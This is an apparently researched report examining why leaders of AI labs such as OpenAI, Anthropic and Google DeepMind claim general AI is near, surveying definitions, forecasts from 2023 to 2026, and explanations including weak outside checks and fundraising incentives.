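# Why leading AI companies say that general AI is near

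## What lab leaders say about general AI, and what needs explaining

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do all or nearly all the intellectual work people can do. The companies that build the most capable AI models have made AGI their goal. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, Google's AI division. People in the field call these companies and divisions labs.

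The labs' leaders have said publicly for several years that AGI is close. By the autumn of 2026, the head of Google DeepMind expected it within two to three years, and the president of OpenAI believed his company had already reached it. In this report, an imminence claim is a public statement that AGI or its equivalent is a few years away or less, and a timeline is a person's estimate of when it will arrive.

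The wider research field has mostly had longer timelines. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and the pooled answers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047. The survey is old for a fast-moving field and asked about a very demanding threshold, which may explain part of the gap between these researchers and the lab leaders. But the gap is large, at nearly twenty years, and the first thing to check is how much of it comes from different definitions of "general AI".

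### Four definitions

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". This is an economic test, so a system that did most paid work better than people would pass even if it never had an original idea in physics. The charter's wording is hard to apply because "most" could refer to jobs, hours or wages, and "work", read literally, includes nursing and roofing as well as office tasks. OpenAI has also used a looser wording in *Our vision for the future of AGI*, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which doesn't mention work.

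Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, avoids the term and prefers "powerful AI". He finds the term too "religious" and "sci-fi", according to the jasmi.news essay *agi (disambiguation)*. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* defines powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks through the same screen and internet connection that a remote employee has, and can run as millions of copies at once. He summarises this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". His definition requires much more intellectual ability than the charter's but less physical labour, since powerful AI needs no body.

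Demis Hassabis, who co-founded and leads DeepMind, defines AGI more strictly than either. In a January 2026 interview with Kantrowitz at Davos, *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*, he described AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities humans have, and stressed the "all". The system would have to come up with a new theory of physics, as Einstein did, or a new genre of art, as Picasso did, and not just solve an equation. He said it would also have to control a body. He has since proposed what he calls the Einstein Test, in which a system is trained only on what people knew in 1911 to see whether it arrives at general relativity.

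Shane Legg, DeepMind's other co-founder still at the lab and its "Chief AGI Scientist", distinguishes two levels of AGI. Minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can do "the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do", a phrase StationLM's *Google DeepMind* transcribes from the lab's podcast. Full AGI covers the whole range of human thought, including the rare achievements that Hassabis has in mind. Under Legg's test for minimal AGI, a system must pass a broad suite of ordinary cognitive tasks, and teams of people with full access to it must then fail to find a weak point after months of trying.

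The date Legg gives for AGI depends on which of his two thresholds is used. In December 2025 he expected minimal AGI in about two years and full AGI three to six years after that, as reported in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. A headline writer could truthfully report from the same interview that he expects AGI around the end of 2027 or between about 2030 and 2033, even though the technological progress he expects is the same in both cases.

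Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, and Legg popularised the term AGI in the early 2000s to set their ambition apart from "narrow" AI built for single tasks. Goertzel's early definition required a system to have some self-understanding and to be able to learn to solve problems it had never met. According to *agi (disambiguation)*, definitions moved over the next two decades toward what someone could measure and sell. In the most extreme case, a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly tied AGI to $100 billion in profits.

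By some older standards, AGI has already arrived. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that language models became general when they began doing things nobody had trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that generality and skill are separate dimensions, since a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Joscha Bach, another early user of the term, disagrees that current systems are general. He thinks a truly general one would learn far more from far less reading. Because the definitions differ this much, people learn little from hearing that AGI is near unless the speaker defines the term.

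### The claims, 2023 to 2026

In his February 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave no date for AGI. He wrote that it might come soon or far in the future, and focused on how to prepare. Three months later, he and fellow OpenAI founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that AI could conceivably exceed expert skill in most domains within ten years.

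AI lab leaders began predicting shorter timelines in late 2024. In September, Altman wrote in *The Intelligence Age* that superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, was possible "in a few thousand days", or roughly eight years. In an October essay, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 but could also take much longer. In January 2025, Altman wrote in *Reflections* that OpenAI was now confident it knew how to build AGI as people had traditionally understood it. According to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, Amodei predicted at Davos that same month that AI would outdo nearly everyone at nearly every task in two to three years. A year later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, and again said it could take longer.

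Hassabis was long the cautious one among lab leaders, which makes his 2026 forecasts the most interesting in the record. *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* ("From 'three to five years' to 'two to three years', Hassabis predicts general AI will arrive sooner", 2026), a report by the Shanghai news site 澎湃新闻 (The Paper), follows them from April to October. The last figure comes from a *Wall Street Journal* profile, which Kanchwala also summarises.

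| Hassabis's forecast | Date | Implied arrival | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five to ten years | January 2026 | 2031–2036 | Kantrowitz |
| Very likely within five years | April 2026 | By 2031 | 澎湃新闻 |
| Three to five years, give or take one | June 2026 | About 2029–2031 | 澎湃新闻 |
| Two to three years | October 2026 | 2028–2029 | Kanchwala |

The far end of Hassabis's range moved from 2036 to 2029 in nine months. His stated definition hardly changed, and in October he still required the full range of human cognitive abilities, so a change of wording cannot explain the shift. The dates should not be read too precisely, though. In the January interview in which he said "five to 10 years", Hassabis also wondered aloud whether such a transformative technology was two years away or five, and Kanchwala notes that news outlets disagree about his earlier numbers.

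In the summer of 2026, some leaders moved from saying that AGI was coming soon to saying that it might already have arrived. Altman said on a podcast in July that AGI was very close and that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 model was near the threshold, according to 龙's report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. Brockman, now the company's president, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, and he closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*).

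Brockman's fuller remarks were softer. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him as saying that AGI had come in bits and pieces, rather than in the one big moment he once predicted, and that it was "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era had begun. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reproduces an exchange from the trade site The New Stack in which a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration. Brockman replied that no contract depended on the term any longer and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Such a concept is hard to test, so his claim commits him to much less than a forecast with a date and a definition would.

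Jensen Huang, who heads Nvidia, which sells the labs most of their chips, also suggested that AGI may have arrived. Legg disagreed, telling the *Financial Times* that it was premature to declare AGI achieved (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). The institute is a new forum for essays on AGI, with Legg and Hassabis among its directors. In their launch essay, they concede that current systems still fail at some basic tasks, but add that "we expect those gaps to be closed soon". The same month, Amodei called on the industry to slow its releases, which Legg thought worth considering.

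In his December 2025 interview, Legg gave minimal AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2028, The Decoder reported. This claim is older than the others but the easiest to check later, because it includes a threshold, a deadline and a probability.

### The retreat from the word

As the dates drew nearer, several of the same people became less enthusiastic about the term "AGI". Altman told CNBC in August 2025 that it was not a very useful term. *Inside the AI Industry's Plot to Kill AGI* (Romero, 2025) lists that remark with others from the period. Eric Schmidt, former head of Google, warned in the *New York Times* that Silicon Valley's fixation on AGI was alienating the public. Meta had adopted the term "personal superintelligence". Elon Musk, who runs the lab xAI, promised superintelligence for the following year, and Huang had joked that he was already surrounded by it. Romero attributes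 the change to money. He argues that AGI justified huge spending while it was a grand and distant vision, but became a burden once investors and Washington wanted results. He rated his theory 75 to 80 percent likely and admitted that he had only "breadcrumbs" to support it.

Much of the same evidence also fits a simpler explanation. As models improve, a single threshold for AGI becomes less useful, because systems meet some versions of it and fail others. In late 2025, for example, Altman told Kantrowitz he wished everyone could agree that AI had "whooshed by" AGI and was heading for superintelligence, but by July 2026 he was describing AGI as very close, and so still ahead. Hassabis rejected Altman's wish outright when Kantrowitz put it to him, saying that AGI should not become "a marketing term for commercial gain" and that it had always had a scientific definition.

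OpenAI's official language changed as well. Its 2018 charter mentions AGI twelve times. In April 2026 Altman published new principles that, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), deal more with the present and less with a future AGI. According to Demystify's blog post *OpenAI Rewrote Its Charter for a World That Already Changed* (2026), the new principles mention AGI twice and omit the charter's promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. The charter gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as an example of "close".

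The labs soon returned to the term "AGI". A little over four months after the new principles, Brockman was welcoming reporters to the AGI era, and the DeepMind Institute opened its website with the words "As we near AGI". Counting uses of the term would misrepresent the labs' confidence, because its use collapsed in the spring and recovered in September while their forecasts moved steadily closer. The record should therefore include claims about superintelligence or powerful AI as well as claims about AGI.

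### What needs explaining

People who ask why the labs keep saying this are often asking four different things.

One question is why people inside the labs privately believe that AGI is near, if they do. The reason could be the evidence they see, who chooses to work there, or motivated reasoning, the habit of judging evidence less critically when it supports what one wants or is paid to believe. Whether the belief is correct is a separate question, though Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that lab leaders had been only slightly too optimistic over the preceding 18 months.

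The decision to speak also needs explaining, since many executives have strong views about their industry's future and keep them to themselves. Brockman's belief may explain what he said on September 3, but it does not explain why he said it at a product launch.

The attention these statements get needs a separate explanation, because it comes from journalists, investors and readers. The labs could make the same statements and be ignored. Brockman hedged several times in one briefing, but Axios took its headline from the line he didn't hedge.

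Finally, a report on these claims should explain why they come from these organisations. Universities and older software companies also employ AI researchers, but their leaders rarely say that AGI is near. Part of the explanation may be that people who already believed in AGI built the organisations that now predict it. Goertzel told Musser that in the 1990s people considered anyone who talked about building thinking machines "a nutcase". Legg belonged to that small circle before he co-founded DeepMind, and OpenAI wrote AGI into its mission years before it had a product that the public used.

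There are five competing explanations, and they don't all answer the same question. The first is that labs face few outside checks, meaning demands from reviewers, customers, courts or regulators that could reject or correct their work, and this leaves room for grand stories. The second is that saying general AI is near raises money, because only an enormous prize can justify what the labs spend. The third is that these claims attract staff, and that people who already expect general AI are the most likely to join and stay. The fourth is that rivals and governments reward boldness, so a lab that sounds cautious loses ground to bolder ones. The fifth is that the labs see the strongest systems before anyone else and are simply reporting what they see.

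All five explanations can be partly true, even of one person. A researcher might join a lab because she already expects AGI, then see results there that strengthen her expectation. She might repeat the forecast on stage because the company is raising money and a competitor spoke the week before, and no reviewer can require her to revise it.

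## The view that labs face too few outside checks

Most people who do research or build products answer to someone who can turn them down. University researchers need reviewers to accept their papers and funders to approve their grants, and ordinary companies need customers. According to this view, AI labs developed with unusually few such checks. They had a great deal of money and no obligation to produce anything in particular, so nobody outside could make them describe their work more modestly than they wanted to.

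Criticism counts as an outside check only if ignoring it has consequences for the forecaster. A column that calls a forecast absurd may not meet that standard.

### From missing checks to a grand story

The reasoning runs in four steps:

1. Reviewers, funders and customers do more than filter out bad work. By rewarding some results and refusing others, they also settle what the work is for.
2. A lab with a rich backer and no required output escapes most of these demands.
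3. The lab's leaders must still tell staff, backers and the public what the money is for. They have no reviewer's or customer's verdict to point to, so they describe a goal instead, and AGI is broad enough to cover almost anything the lab does.
4. Nobody outside can reject that description, so the leaders can keep repeating it and make it bolder.

No published work seems to set out all four steps together. The support comes in pieces, mostly from authors who were studying something else.

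The best evidence on how universities and labs differ comes from 42 interviews with members of the AI research community, which Shevlane conducted between 2019 and 2021 for his Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*. The thesis is mainly about how researchers share work that might be dangerous, but an OpenAI employee, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, recalled asking why universities weren't building the largest models in a talk with the head of engineering at a North American university. The engineer said that universities spread their costs over papers and find it very hard to put millions of dollars into something that yields only one. Shevlane estimates that a model like GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, would have cost a university group on the order of $10 million. OpenAI, which didn't count papers, built the model, but a department that does count them could hardly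 have justified the expense.

A doctoral student, called Alexis in the thesis, said that industry researchers had reason to push capabilities and come up with a better generative model, and that "it doesn't really matter what you use it for". Alexis added that these researchers wanted to see better samples or better likelihood scores, which measure how well a model predicts its data. Their work was therefore held to a measure, but a rising score shows only that a model has improved, not why anyone should want the improvement. Companies give a reason to want it when they say "We are building AGI".

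Shevlane never draws this conclusion. He did not ask why labs talk about AGI, and his interviews ended before ChatGPT gave OpenAI a mass market. He also joined DeepMind as a researcher in April 2022, after finishing his draft.

OpenAI at its founding is the clearest case of a lab with rich backers who required no output. Its 2015 founding statement described a non-profit "free from financial obligations", according to an opinion column in the Taipei Times (2025). The founders meant this as a safeguard, since a lab that owed nobody a profit could put humanity first. But it also meant that no customer or shareholder could tell the lab its goal was too ambitious.

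Some labs, however, kept more academic habits than others. The newsletter essay *Google* quotes an early 2023 interview with a former DeepMind researcher, who said that DeepMind had mainly hired elite academics still building their publication records. Credit went to a paper's first and last authors, the researcher said, which steered people into speculative projects with two or three members. OpenAI, by the same account, was an organisation of hackers and builders. The contrast fits the view that labs face too few outside checks in one respect, since Hassabis was for years more cautious about dates than Altman. But DeepMind's founders had AGI as their goal throughout, so an academic culture at most made their forecasts more cautious.

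Diehl's *AGI Discourse as Kayfabe* comes closest to linking missing checks to storytelling. Kayfabe is professional wrestlers' practice of treating a staged fight as real. Diehl argues that the story keeps going precisely because AGI has no clear meaning, which leaves everyone free to perform. But he is writing about missing definitions rather than missing reviewers. He also thinks the participants know they are performing, which the few-checks view doesn't require, since a sincere believer whom nobody can correct would make the same speeches.

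### Why AGI rather than a smaller promise

A lab free to tell any story about its work could have promised something more modest than AGI, such as better office software, a cure for one disease or a scientific theory of intelligence. No profession exists to evaluate AGI, but each of these promises would have put the lab back under outside review. Customers would have tried the software, doctors would have tested the cure, and psychologists and neuroscientists would have reviewed the theory.

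The promise of AGI also includes all the smaller promises. According to the Taipei Times column, Altman has said that AGI would create abundance, and Hassabis that it would cure cancer and solve climate change. Bloomberg's *Why All the Buzz About AGI?* (2025) describes how AGI went from a fringe idea to one that guides the labs' research plans, their marketing and debates about policy. A lab that promised only a cancer drug would need separate stories for the engineers who build its coding tools and for senators worried about China. The full title of AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* calls AGI "the argument to end all arguments". A large enough promised benefit can outweigh any objection about cost, energy use or copyright.

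Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, explains why such a broad promise lasts. Hype is a promise about a technology that goes beyond the evidence and attracts attention or money, and it normally fades when the technology disappoints. His own term, "deep hype", refers to promises of a distant, vaguely described transformation of civilisation, which nobody can verify now. Vague promises also attract backers who want different things, and they let promoters rename the goal or change direction after a disappointment. People who promised something as specific as insulin would find it much harder to recover from failure.

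For example, OpenAI needed no outside approval to change its definition of AGI. Its charter requires systems that outperform humans, but a later statement requires only performance "comparable to humans across a broad spectrum of tasks". The forum post *AGI Hype* compares the two and points out that a dependable replacement for a remote worker could meet the looser definition.

But the theory of deep hype fits the claims of 2023 better than those of 2026. In 2023 Altman gave no date, but by late 2026 Hassabis and Legg had both said what they meant by AGI and given near dates for it, so anyone will soon be able to check whether they were right. A speaker who wanted only to avoid correction would keep the date distant and the wording loose. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports a loosely worded claim by Altman, that we are "in the singularity". The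 singularity usually means a point past which AI changes the world too fast for anyone to foresee the results, and it is hard to think of evidence that would force him to withdraw the claim. Freedom from checks can explain why labs talk about AGI, but it does much less to explain why some of their leaders give near dates for it.

### Generous grants, then benchmarks

AI research has had a long period of weak oversight before, which provides a rough test of the explanation. Koch and Peterson (2024) reconstruct this history in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, using 45 interviews, archives and an analysis of 90,000 papers. They distinguish two ways of judging research. In organic evaluation, which is slow and decentralised, other scientists review a paper, try out its ideas, and then build on it or forget it. Formal evaluation applies a fixed measure, which in AI is usually a score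 on a benchmark, a standard test that all competing systems take.

From the 1950s to the late 1980s, AI research faced few outside checks. Its main funder was DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, whose early computing director believed in funding "people, not projects". The agency gave MIT $2.2 million in 1963, worth more than $20 million today, and for the next three decades it made yearly grants of two to three million dollars to leading researchers at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. It attached few conditions. Some of its programme managers lacked the training to assess the work, and grant holders had an understanding not to embarrass one another in front of them. By one account, the managers judged progress by how confident or nervous the speakers looked. Edward Feigenbaum, a leading researcher of the time, recalled that when scientists wrote unconvincing military justifications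 for their projects, DARPA's staff wrote better ones for them.

Koch and Peterson write that researchers in those years could "trade in hype rather than measured progress". In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. Researchers solved small puzzles and presented them as steps toward general intelligence, a habit that the linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel named "the fallacy of the first step". The engineer Stuart Dreyfus compared it to claiming that the first primate to climb a tree was on its way to the moon.

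This combination of lots of money, weak oversight and grand forecasts is what we would expect if too few outside checks lead to bold claims. But the same history also supports another explanation, because researchers with little solid progress to show used hype to justify continued funding. We therefore can't tell from this case whether they made bold claims because no one stopped them or because the claims helped bring in funding.

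Having customers did not fix the problem either. In the late 1970s and 1980s, companies began selling expert systems, programs that drew conclusions from hand-written if-then rules. The rules worked for narrow jobs such as sorting loan applicants, but investors also invested heavily in ambitious ones such as medical diagnosis. One medical program diagnosed a man with a disease of the female reproductive system because nobody had written a rule to exclude it. By 1984, prominent researchers were warning the public about the technology's limits. The market eventually corrected the claims when start-ups closed and funding collapsed, but this took years.

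DARPA then changed how it judged the field. In 1985 Allen Sears, a programme manager with a small budget for speech recognition, proposed a competition in which teams would build systems to transcribe recordings that the systems had never processed. The most accurate system would win the grant, and every team would have to share its methods. In the first contest, in 1987, a statistical system from the company BBN narrowly beat a rule-based one from Carnegie Mellon. A year later, with five more teams competing, the statistical approach won decisively. Researchers had dismissed it for years as "dumb engineering", but they changed their minds after two rounds in which systems were scored on how many words they transcribed correctly.

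This part of the history counts against the view that labs face too few outside checks, because benchmarks are a harsh outside check. Koch and Peterson argue that AI made its most dramatic progress after researchers gave up their freedom and let funders set the tasks. Today's labs come out of that tradition, and their staff have spent their careers competing on public scores. Koch and Peterson also describe companies as less free than this view implies, since industry has to pursue research that will yield quick applications at low financial risk.

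The checks weakened again after 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin and researchers learned that larger networks trained on more data kept scoring better. Only large technology firms could afford the largest networks. In 2022 Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent at least $20 billion on AI research, while the US government spent a little over $6 billion. A former research director at Baidu told Koch and Peterson that the federal standards agency, which had helped run the early contests, "no longer matters". Industry and its partners at elite universities now write most of the field's benchmarks. Peer review has weakened too, and OpenAI submits its technical reports to journals or conferences only occasionally.

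Even a fully independent benchmark would not directly test whether AGI is near, because it measures only what a system can do today on a fixed set of tasks. Anyone forecasting AGI also has to judge how well those tasks represent general ability and how fast scores will keep rising. Simon had almost no such record when he made his chess forecast. Lab leaders today have decades of rising scores, so their forecasts rest on better evidence than his did, but no benchmark can settle either judgement.

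### Two essays and their missing critics

In the autumn of 2024, Altman and Amodei each published a long-range vision of AI on a personal website, where no editor or referee could ask for changes. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares the two essays closely and finds the same four rhetorical moves in both, although they differ in length and style. Altman's *The Intelligence Age* is about a thousand words long and prophetic in tone. Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* is ten times longer, hedged and full of biology.

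| Move | What the writer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Self-exemption | Disowns the role of prophet, then makes prophecies | Amodei criticises AI leaders who talk like prophets, then foresees doubled human lifespans |
| Teleological naturalisation | Presents AI as the next stage of history rather than the result of companies' choices | Altman puts the "Intelligence Age" after the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages |
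| Qualified acknowledgment | Concedes a risk but leaves the forecast unchanged | Altman admits that jobs will change, then says he has no fear of running out of things to do |
| Implicit indispensability | Describes a future that depends on the company while leaving out its commercial interests | Neither essay discusses competitors, revenue or investors |

Barkett calls the result a sociotechnical imaginary, a term from the scholars Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim for a shared, publicly performed picture of a desirable future that people expect to reach through technology. Jasanoff and Kim developed it to study governments, such as the US government, which promoted nuclear power as "Atoms for Peace". Voters can remove a government whose picture of the future they dislike, but they have no such power over OpenAI or Anthropic.

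Barkett argues that journalists, regulators and popular culture once spread computer companies' announcements about the future but also disputed and revised them. He thinks these groups are now weaker, because hardly anyone outside a few labs understands what the newest systems can do. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) provides some support for this. It reports interviews with 25 researchers from labs, universities and elsewhere, held in August and September 2025. Seventeen of them expected companies or governments to increasingly keep AI systems with advanced coding or research skills for internal use. If those 17 are right, outsiders will be arguing about systems they can't try.

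Two essays are a very small sample, and these two belong to the same genre and appeared within weeks of each other. Barkett accepts that imitation or shared market pressure may explain part of the resemblance. The study has no evidence about whether readers believed either essay, and it lacks a comparison case. Chief executives have long written about railways, electricity and the internet in exalted terms, and someone would need to look for the four moves in those texts before attributing them to the unusual position of AI labs. A similar essay by the head of a drug company would be especially useful, because regulators closely police what drug companies claim about their medicines. If it made the same moves, weak checks would be a poor explanation for them.

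Barkett's point about critics is also too broad. AGI forecasts have many opponents, including some inside the industry. Legg, for example, publicly disputed the claim that AGI had arrived. These critics can publish whatever they like, but they can't inspect an unreleased model or make a chief executive issue a correction.

### Whether the goal weakens the science

The few-checks view holds that weak scrutiny makes talk of AGI easier. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that the reverse is also true, because researchers who adopt AGI as their goal end up with weaker scrutiny. The sixteen authors, two of them at Google, list six "traps" for the field, two of which are most relevant here.

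Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call one trap "Supercharging Bad Science". In a proper experiment, researchers say in advance what result would count as failure. Researchers working toward AGI in general can't do this, because nobody has agreed what AGI is, so they can present almost any interesting result as progress. The other trap is "Generality Debt", named by analogy with shortcuts in software that programmers must fix later. Researchers say they want a "general" system but put off deciding what it should be general at. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues count eight meanings of the word in machine learning, from handling many kinds of task to doing things that surprise people. They add that well-funded companies announce results in preprints, which are papers released without peer review, and so gain the standing of science without passing its usual tests.

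One experiment shows the kind of mistake they have in mind. In 2023 two MIT researchers, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, reported that they could extract a map of the world from a language model's internal activity. The finding spread quickly online, and many people took it to mean that the model understood geography. Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, gave a small, untrained neural network blurred coordinates for places in ten countries, mixed with a large amount of random data. They recovered a rough map using a similar statistical readout. Anyone can recover a map from a system whose input contains it, so the map alone is not evidence of general intelligence.

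Altmeyer and colleagues appeal to what the sociologist Robert Merton in 1942 called organised scepticism, the norm that scientists suspend judgement on a claim until others have examined it with detachment. They blame its decline on a race toward "Big Outcome Statements", which they find in academic publishing as well as in industry. This weakens the idea that universities check their claims while labs do not. Scepticism still did some good in the case of the map, since Gurnee and Tegmark revised their paper to make more careful claims after public criticism.

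An obvious reply to Blili-Hamelin and colleagues is that the field needs a better definition of AGI, not a different goal. Researchers have proposed some, including a scale of levels modelled on the one for self-driving cars. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that such work may help, but argue that people are often drawn to AGI because they want one grand vision for the whole field, and that this works against the many specific goals that would make research testable. They also doubt that any careful definition could remove the glamour of the words "general" and "intelligence".

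Their paper relies on examples rather than measurements. Nobody has compared a sample of papers aimed at AGI with other machine-learning papers to see which hold up better, and several of the faults it lists, such as chasing the top score on a popular benchmark, are common in work unrelated to AGI. The paper makes a good case that research is hard to test against a vague goal, but how much this has damaged the labs' research is unknown.

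### Customers, investors and regulators

The main objection to the few-checks view is that it describes the labs as they used to be. OpenAI now sells products to a mass market, and DeepMind's website has dropped material on health research and new forms of energy in favour of Google's Gemini models, according to the Taipei Times column. A start-up founder told Field and colleagues that the labs "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and must manage investors' expectations and show growing revenue. These heavy demands grew over the same years in which the claims about AGI became bolder, whereas the view seems to predict that claims would become more cautious as outside demands grew.

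Defenders of this view can answer that nearly all these demands apply to products, not forecasts. If a bank pays for a coding model, its programmers can see within days whether the code works, and the bank can cancel if it doesn't. But the bank loses nothing if AGI arrives in 2040 instead of 2028, because it bought this year's model. It therefore has no reason to complain about the lab's forecast, and the lab need not worry that it will.

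A good product may even make the forecast more persuasive. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) speculates that people are more likely to see general intelligence in a system that chats fluently and confidently than in one with narrower skills. If so, customers satisfied with a chatbot will be more inclined to believe its maker's forecast, even though they have tested only the chatbot.

Regulation, where it exists, also usually applies to the sale or use of a technology and not to its creation, Shevlane observes. The draft of the European Union's AI Act that he examined placed its duties on "providers", meaning those who develop a system in order to put it on the market or into service. Officials can use such a law to demand safer behaviour from a model, but it gives no one the power to demand a more defensible forecast of when AGI will arrive.

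Investors come closest to checking forecasts, because they are paying for profits they expect in the future. But they mainly see revenue, and those who hope to sell their shares at a higher price may welcome a bold prediction. A company that offers shares to the public has a stricter duty, since investors can sue over misleading statements in its filings. Essays, podcasts and launch events have mostly carried no such risk.

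Labs restrict what their employees publish. Miles Brundage, who worked on preparing for AGI at OpenAI, said when he resigned that some limits on publishing were reasonable in industry but that for him they had "become too much". The forum post *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI* takes this to mean that the company was policing his work too strictly. These limits are an internal check, and managers can use them to hold back an awkward paper as easily as an exaggerated one. They do not protect outsiders against a forecast that the chief executive wants to make.

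Labs can also drop a forecast with few consequences. Gizmodo's *Will 2026 Be the Year That the AI Industry Stops Crowing* criticised the industry for backing away from AGI after trillions of dollars had been earmarked for data centres meant to achieve it. A manufacturer that took deposits for a product and then withdrew it would owe refunds. Altman owed nobody anything when he called AGI an unhelpful term, and a year later he was free to say that it was very close.

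The distinction between products and forecasts answers the objection about customers, but it raises another, because hardly anyone's forecasts face a formal check. A professor who says that AGI is fifty years off will not lose a grant for being wrong, and the thousands of researchers who answer surveys about AI face no penalty for their answers. If hardly anyone's forecasts are checked, the lack of checks can't explain why lab leaders give shorter timelines than most academics do.

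A defender of this view might reply that academics face an informal check. Some of the people Field and colleagues interviewed described a sceptical culture among peer reviewers and a fear of losing funding if they raised scenarios of runaway AI progress. This supports the explanation, but reviewers who frown on bold forecasts will discourage true ones as well as false ones, so academics' caution may owe as much to their surroundings as the labs' confidence does. A check improves forecasts only if it penalises error, and none of the checks on either side clearly does that.

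The view also leaves out motive, because a lack of outside checks allows a lab leader to announce that AGI is near but gives no reason to do it. Google founded its Google Brain lab in 2011, and Facebook hired Yann LeCun to start an AI lab in 2013. Both labs had very rich parent companies, so unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, neither had to persuade outside investors to pay for its next model. Both became known for publishing papers and releasing software rather than for announcing that AGI was close.

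## The view that the claims raise money

OpenAI and Anthropic spend money years before they can earn it back, and depend on investors to cover the gap. According to this view, investors will pay more for a lab that is close to AGI, so the labs' leaders say that it is near. Even a chief executive who sincerely expects AGI soon chooses when to say so and to whom, and has a financial reason to say it often.

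### Why a lab needs outside money

A lab pays for a model before anyone can buy it. Training takes chips, electricity and buildings, and serving customers takes more of all three. The lab can rent computing power at short notice, but at a higher price. To get it cheaply, the lab has to commit years ahead to buying capacity with revenue it hopes to have by then.

Anthropic ran into this problem in the summer of 2026, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Its quarterly revenue rose to $17 billion from $1.4 billion a year earlier, but an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter became a loss of $567 million in the third. The company mainly blamed computing bought under short-term commitments. It also booked $2 billion in charges for a programme that matches its employees' donations. Without those charges and the cost of paying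 staff in shares, it would have made a profit.

Anthropic therefore comes fairly close to paying its current bills. Its future bills are the larger problem, because it has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate and six times the $146.6 billion it had available in cash, short-term investments and credit.

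OpenAI's current business is much further from covering its costs than Anthropic's. In the same quarter, it spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue, according to the figures in Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). The companies count revenue differently, since Anthropic includes all its sales through cloud partners, while OpenAI includes only its share of some such sales.

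| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | About 47% | Almost 50% |
| Adjusted operating result, as a share of revenue | 15% profit | 109% loss |
| Spending commitments | About $895 billion in total | $250 billion to Microsoft alone, agreed in October 2025 |

Companies with commitments on this scale have to keep persuading outsiders to fund them. Amazon, for example, said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026).

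### What a nearer date is worth

Investors discount money that they will receive later. Someone who could earn 20 percent a year on an equally risky investment will pay only $1 now for $1.20 next year. For a single large payoff that may or may not arrive, the calculation is:

value today = p × X / (1 + r)^T

Here p is the chance of success, X is the payoff, r is the yearly return the investor requires, and T is the number of years to wait.

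Suppose, for illustration, that AGI would be worth $20 trillion to the company that built it, that the company has a 10 percent chance of succeeding, and that investors require a return of 20 percent a year. The company is then worth about $0.32 trillion today if AGI is ten years away, and about $1.16 trillion if it is three years away. The nearer date makes the company worth 3.6 times as much, even though the payoff and the chance of success are the same.

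To get the same increase with AGI still ten years away, the company would have to convince investors that its chance of success was 36 percent instead of 10. That would take a lot of evidence, whereas a chief executive can simply predict an earlier date in an interview.

An earlier date for general AI also makes the wait look cheaper to investors. If OpenAI kept losing $10.9 billion a quarter, its third-quarter loss, investors would have to cover about $131 billion over three years and $436 billion over ten.

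The size of the effect depends heavily on r. Venture investors ask for high returns partly because most of their companies fail, and p already allows for failure, so a rate of 20 percent may count the same risk twice. At 10 percent, the nearer date multiplies the value by only 1.9, and at 5 percent by 1.4.

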